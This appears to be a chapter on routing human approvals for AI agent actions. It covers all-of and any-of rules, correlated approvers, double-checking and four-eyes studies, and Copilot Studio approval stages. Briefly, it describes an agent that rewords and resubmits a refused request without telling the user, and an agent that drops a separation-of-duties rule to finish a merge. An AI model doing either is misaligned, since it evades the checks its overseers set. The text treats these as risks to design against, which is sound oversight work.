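*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, gives examples of all-of and any-of approval rules. A purchase might need the requester's authorization, the manager's approval and the finance department's release of the budget. Any of the three can veto it, so the rule is all-of. An emergency exception that any senior clinician may grant follows an any-of rule. *SARC* makes all-of the default and requires a builder who wants any-of to declare it and specify who qualifies. Otherwise, an agent might proceed after one person agreed,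 without the other approvals it needed.

Besanson represents all-of as the intersection of people's authority, but a builder shouldn't apply this literally to the merge. If authority means the set of records someone may change, the account manager's 300 records and the other teams' 900 don't overlap, so their intersection is empty. Besanson's software aborts a workflow when the combined authority is empty, so it would stop the merge even if everybody had agreed. The merge instead needs approvers whose authority together covers all 1,200 records, and each must agree to their part.

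### How each rule combines mistakes

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organization's structure combines its members' errors. In the model in their 1985 draft, reviewers sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office accept it, which is an all-of rule. In a *polyarchy*, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects goes to the other, which is an any-of rule.

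If each approver has a chance $p$ of approving an action and they judge independently, the chances that it goes ahead are

$$P_{\text{all}} = p^2, \qquad P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^2$$

The any-of rule approves more good actions and more bad ones, by $2p(1-p)$ in each case. Suppose each approver passes 95% of good actions and 30% of bad ones:

| Rule | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved |
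|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 30% |
| Both must agree | 90.25% | 9% |
| Either is enough | 99.75% | 51% |
| Two of three must agree | 99.3% | 21.6% |

The choice between the rules depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad. Compared with a single approver, requiring two approvals (the all-of rule) stops 10.5 more bad actions on average and blocks about 45 more good ones. Leaving aside the second approver's time, this is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad action is more than about 4.3 times the benefit of a good one. Below that ratio, the any-of rule does better than a single approver, because it adds exactly as many approvals of each kind as the all-of rule removes.

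A wrong merge could lose a customer's order history, while a correct one saves sending a duplicate brochure, so the all-of rule is probably better for merges. But Sah and Stiglitz show that the any-of rule does relatively better as the proposals improve. If 99% of requests were good instead of 95%, the loss from a bad action would have to be about 22 times the gain from a good one to justify requiring both approvals.

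A company can also require some, but not all, of the approvers to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes how much agreement a committee should require. In the table, requiring two approvals out of three does better than a single approver on both good and bad actions, although it takes more of people's time. This rule would suit three equally qualified members of the data-quality desk, but not three sales teams that each own some of the records, because two teams could outvote the third about its own customers.

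### Resubmitting a refused request

If the first member to answer settles a request in a shared queue, a bad action has a 30% chance of approval, the same as with a single approver. Any member can approve the request, as under an any-of rule, but the queue differs because a first refusal also settles it.

That changes if the account manager can resubmit a refused merge and reach a different member. With two attempts, the chance that a bad action gets through is 51%, the same as under the any-of rule. It rises to 66% with three attempts and 83% with five. Even if every attempt needs two approvals, five attempts raise the chance from 9% to 38%.

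An agent often receives the reason for a refusal and, to finish its task, might reword the request and resend it without telling the account manager. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a project gets at most two chances because neither firm reviews it twice, but a queue has no such limit unless the builder adds one.

The company should allow some resubmissions, because a reviewer may refuse a request over a mistake that the account manager can fix. If a reviewer rejects ten pairs, the account manager should be able to remove them and try again. The new request could return to the same reviewer or go to another one with the earlier refusal and a list of changes attached. The software should identify resubmissions by comparing the records affected, since the same merge could be submitted under a new title.

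### When approvers make the same mistakes

Requiring both approvals reduces bad actions to 9% only if the approvers judge independently. Two people who both read "1,200 duplicates confirmed" may make the same mistake. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their decisions on bad actions, the chance that both approve one is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

This is 9% with no correlation, 19.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and 30% if the approvers always make the same decision, in which case the second approver adds nothing.

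Knowing that someone else is checking can also make people check less. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Among those with partners, one group expected only the team's performance to count, while another expected feedback on their own performance afterward.

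Participants who had a partner but no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

If the 25% drop applied to the approvers in the table, who each stop 70% of bad actions, each would stop 52.5%. Together they would still stop about 77% if their mistakes were independent. In this example, lower effort alone wouldn't cancel the benefit of a second approver, but it could if both approvers also missed the same bad actions. The participants were monitoring a machine, not approving requests, so the drop may be a different size for approvers. A company could still tell approvers that somebody will recheck a sample of each person's decisions and give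 them the results.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on real work in a children's hospital, where 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1%) received an independent check. For 3,296 (92.5%), the check was *primed*, meaning one nurse shared information that might influence the other. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

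For doses that required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses performed one, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had a useful benefit or none. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to tell us much about how well independent checks work. The study shows that staff can comply with a two-person rule almost every time without making two independent judgments.

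Double-checking wasn't mandatory for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do it for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. Nurses may check more carefully when they have chosen to, or those who volunteer for a second check may be more careful anyway. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

The wider evidence is also inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. Most of the comparisons in that review didn't define independent checking or examine whether it happened. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a recorded check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently.

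To keep approvals independent, the software could hide each approver's answer until everyone has responded. It could also show approvers the original customer records and contracts instead of the agent's summary.

### Two people who both benefit

Giving two approvers independent facts doesn't help much if both gain from a bad action. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) used a bribery game to test the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to act together. One player could offer an official up to 12 units of experimental money, which the game tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favor, which gave the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. In some sessions, the public's losses came out of a donation to Doctors without Borders.

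Some bribers faced one official and others faced two. If the two officials disagreed, they learned each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the bribe or the favor.

Schikora found that corruption became more common with a second official, even when each official's payoffs stayed the same. If the officials had decided independently, it should have become less common, because two officials who would each go along with it half the time would both do so only a quarter of the time. The messages suggest that officials helped each other see how cooperating with the briber would pay over the game's ten rounds, and that the wish for profit crowded out concern for others.

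This doesn't mean a second approver generally increases fraud, because the two officials both profited, could talk before deciding and dealt with the same briber repeatedly. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the briber's side and found that it made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

A colleague who shares the account manager's commission is in a similar position to Schikora's second official. The salesperson who would lose the customer has the opposite incentive. If the company is mainly worried about theft, that salesperson's approval is a better safeguard than the colleague's.

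### The routing rule

A company can now turn the two tests, knowledge and authority, into an ordered rule for choosing approvers:

1. **Identify the effect and the account.** List what the action would change or disclose, whether anyone can undo it, and whose permissions the agent will use. Then decide whether it needs approval at all.
2. **List whose authority is needed.** Divide the action into parts that belong to different owners, and list the people who may permit each part. Anyone who merely has access to the system stays off the list.
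3. **Remove the requester where a second person is required.** This guards against the requester's own mistakes and dishonesty. It applies to everyone whose instructions shaped the action.
4. **Keep those with the needed knowledge.** If nobody with authority can judge the action, someone who can should advise them before they decide.
5. **Choose a person or a queue.** Use a named person when the answer depends on knowing particular customers or systems, and a queue when several people are equally qualified.
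6. **Name a substitute.** Put the substitute through the same steps, and specify that the action won't proceed if nobody answers.

For each part $i$ of the action, let $A_i$ be the people with authority, $X_i$ the people whom the third step excludes and $K_i$ the people with enough knowledge. The eligible approvers are

$$E_i = (A_i \setminus X_i) \cap K_i$$

Under an all-of rule across the parts, the action can go ahead once any one person from each $E_i$ has approved. A company that wants two independent opinions on one part can require approvals from two people in that group.

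A retired account manager may know the customers better than anyone, but she has no authority over their records, so she belongs in step 4 as an adviser.

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026), a design for managing what company agents may read and do, offers a scale of approval requirements that could help with step 1. An agent may read information and draft documents freely. To send an internal message, it needs the user's confirmation in the agent's own interface. To sign a contract, it needs approval through a separate channel with another proof of identity, such as a fingerprint. The agent may not take some actions at all, such as dismissing an employee.

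The separate channel prevents the agent from approving its own action, but the company still has to choose whom to ask.

### Stages and conditions in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, the Microsoft tool used for the expense exercise, can express part of this rule. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes three building blocks: a *manual stage*, in which people make a decision; an *AI stage*, in which a language model makes it; and a *condition*, which determines where the request goes next.

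For each manual stage, the builder chooses "Everyone must approve" or "First to respond". The stages normally run in order, and a rejection at any stage ends the process, so a series of stages forms an all-of rule. In Microsoft's example, an expense claim goes through these steps:

1. An AI stage screens the claim.
2. A condition approves it if the amount is $5,000 or less.
3. For larger amounts, the manager decides.
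4. Another AI stage checks the budget.
5. Finance staff make the final decision.

The finance staff see a request only after the manager and the AI have approved it, so they are primed to approve it too.

An AI stage can also fail to decide. Microsoft describes a $400 claim subject to contradictory instructions, one to approve anything under $500 and another to reject anything over $300. By default, an undecided request continues to the next stage. If the claim passes through the $5,000 condition on the way, it could end up approved even though neither a person nor the model approved it. A builder should test this case and could set the AI stage to send undecided claims to the manager.

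Most of the routing rule still has to be applied before the first stage. Conditions can compare only inputs the builder has supplied, such as an amount. For the merge, an earlier step would have to count each team's records, and a condition could then skip teams with none. Microsoft's *Human in the loop* specifies that approvers are identified by email address or user ID, so an earlier step also has to find the right salespeople and exclude the requester.

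A rejection ends the whole process, so if all 600 pairs were in one approval, a dispute over one pair would stop the others. The builder could start a separate approval for each group of pairs that have the same owners.

Microsoft still labels advanced approvals in agent flows a preview and doesn't intend the feature for production use. Microsoft's older page, *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)*, listed reminders and delegation among the functions the company expected to add later, so a builder who needs substitute approvers would have to check whether delegation is now available.

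In Copilot Studio, a flow fails if the builder assigns the same person to two stages. This prevents one person from giving two supposedly separate approvals, but it can also block a small team whose rules allow one person to fill two roles.

### When no eligible approver remains

Ana, Ben and Carla work in a small team. Each merge needs a business approval from one person and a technical approval from another, and neither may be the requester. Ana and Ben may give the business approval, and Ben and Carla may give the technical one.

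If Ana requests a merge, Ben can approve the business side and Carla the technical side. If Carla is on holiday, only Ben is left, and the rules don't let him give both approvals. The team then can't approve the merge, even though each rule is reasonable and Ben is qualified for either role.

In computer science, the *workflow satisfiability problem* is the general question of whether any assignment of people to the steps in a process satisfies every rule about who may perform each step and who may combine them.

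When the available people can cover every required approval, the software also has to assign them so that they do. Suppose all three are at work and Carla makes the request. Only Ben can give the technical approval, while either Ana or Ben can give the business approval. If the business request goes into a queue and Ben takes it first, nobody is left to give the technical approval, and the merge gets stuck. The software should work out the whole assignment first and offer the business request only to Ana.

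For a small team, a computer can try every way of assigning people to approvals. Two approvals and three people give nine combinations. Five approvals and 20 people give 3.2 million, and the number grows quickly with each added approval, so a large workflow needs a more efficient search.

The company should run this check when it writes the rules, once for each possible combination of requester and absence. In Ana's team, every merge needs three different people, so any absence blocks all merges. Adding a fourth person who may give either approval would solve this, because the remaining three could cover any single absence.

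If no valid assignment exists when a request arrives, the action should wait. An agent that dropped the "different people" rule to get the merge done would remove the protection when the team was short of staff. Besanson's design similarly aborts when the combined authority is empty, and it sends a request to a human if someone wants to use a combination of approvers that the rules don't include.

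### Routing the customer merge

The account manager's merge contains 600 pairs of records. The agent's own account can change all of them and nobody can undo the merge, so the company needs approval for every pair.

Ownership, looked up record by record, divides the pairs into three groups:

| Pairs | Who approves |
|---|---|
| 120 with both records hers | A colleague who knows these customers and may approve changes to her records |
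| 60 with one record hers | The account manager for her record, and the salesperson who holds the other |
| 420 with both records held by other teams | The salesperson or salespeople who hold the two records |

She can't be the only approver of the 120 pairs, because the merge is irreversible and she might be wrong about the switchboard numbers. If no colleague has both the knowledge and the authority, her manager can decide after someone who has worked with the customers checks the pairs.

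For the 60 mixed pairs, she can approve the change to her own record because the other salesperson already provides a second judgment and has a reason to object if the merge would take the customer away from them. She has no authority over the remaining 420 pairs, so step 2 excludes her.

The data team must also approve the whole operation. Any trained member can decide whether the database can handle 600 merges, so this request can go to a queue. Their approval shouldn't count as another check on whether the pairs match. If the data team can't tell that the Leeds and London branches have separate contracts, it will approve that pair no matter how careful it is. With one salesperson checking each pair, the chance of a wrong pair getting through then stays at 30% instead of falling to 9%.

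Each salesperson should see only their own pairs, the account manager's original instruction, and the rule the agent used to match the records. They should answer without seeing the others' decisions. Their substitutes should be colleagues who know the same customers, since the next person in the staff directory may not know them.

Several people take longer to answer than one, so the agent shouldn't hold every merge until all the answers are in. When the deadline comes, it can merge the pairs that have all their approvals and leave the rest. Just before each merge, the software should check that the records, their owners and the agent's permissions haven't changed. By then, the billing team should also have had a chance to object to losing the old customer numbers.

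### Routing a small edit

On another day, the account manager asks the agent to correct a phone number in one of her own 300 records. The agent uses her permissions, and the database keeps the old number so she can restore it.

The same steps now lead to a much shorter route. She has authority over the record, she knows the customer, and the company doesn't require a second person for a reversible change to one field. She can compare the old and new numbers in the chat and approve the edit herself. If she has gone home, the edit can wait until morning, so she needs no substitute.

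The company might even let the agent make such corrections without asking, provided the permission covers only fields where an edit can't do much harm. Changing the bank account that receives the customer's refunds would also affect just one field in one of her records, but she could use the change to redirect the customer's money to herself, and restoring the old account number wouldn't recover a payment already sent. That edit needs a second approver, preferably someone in finance who can confirm the new account with the customer.
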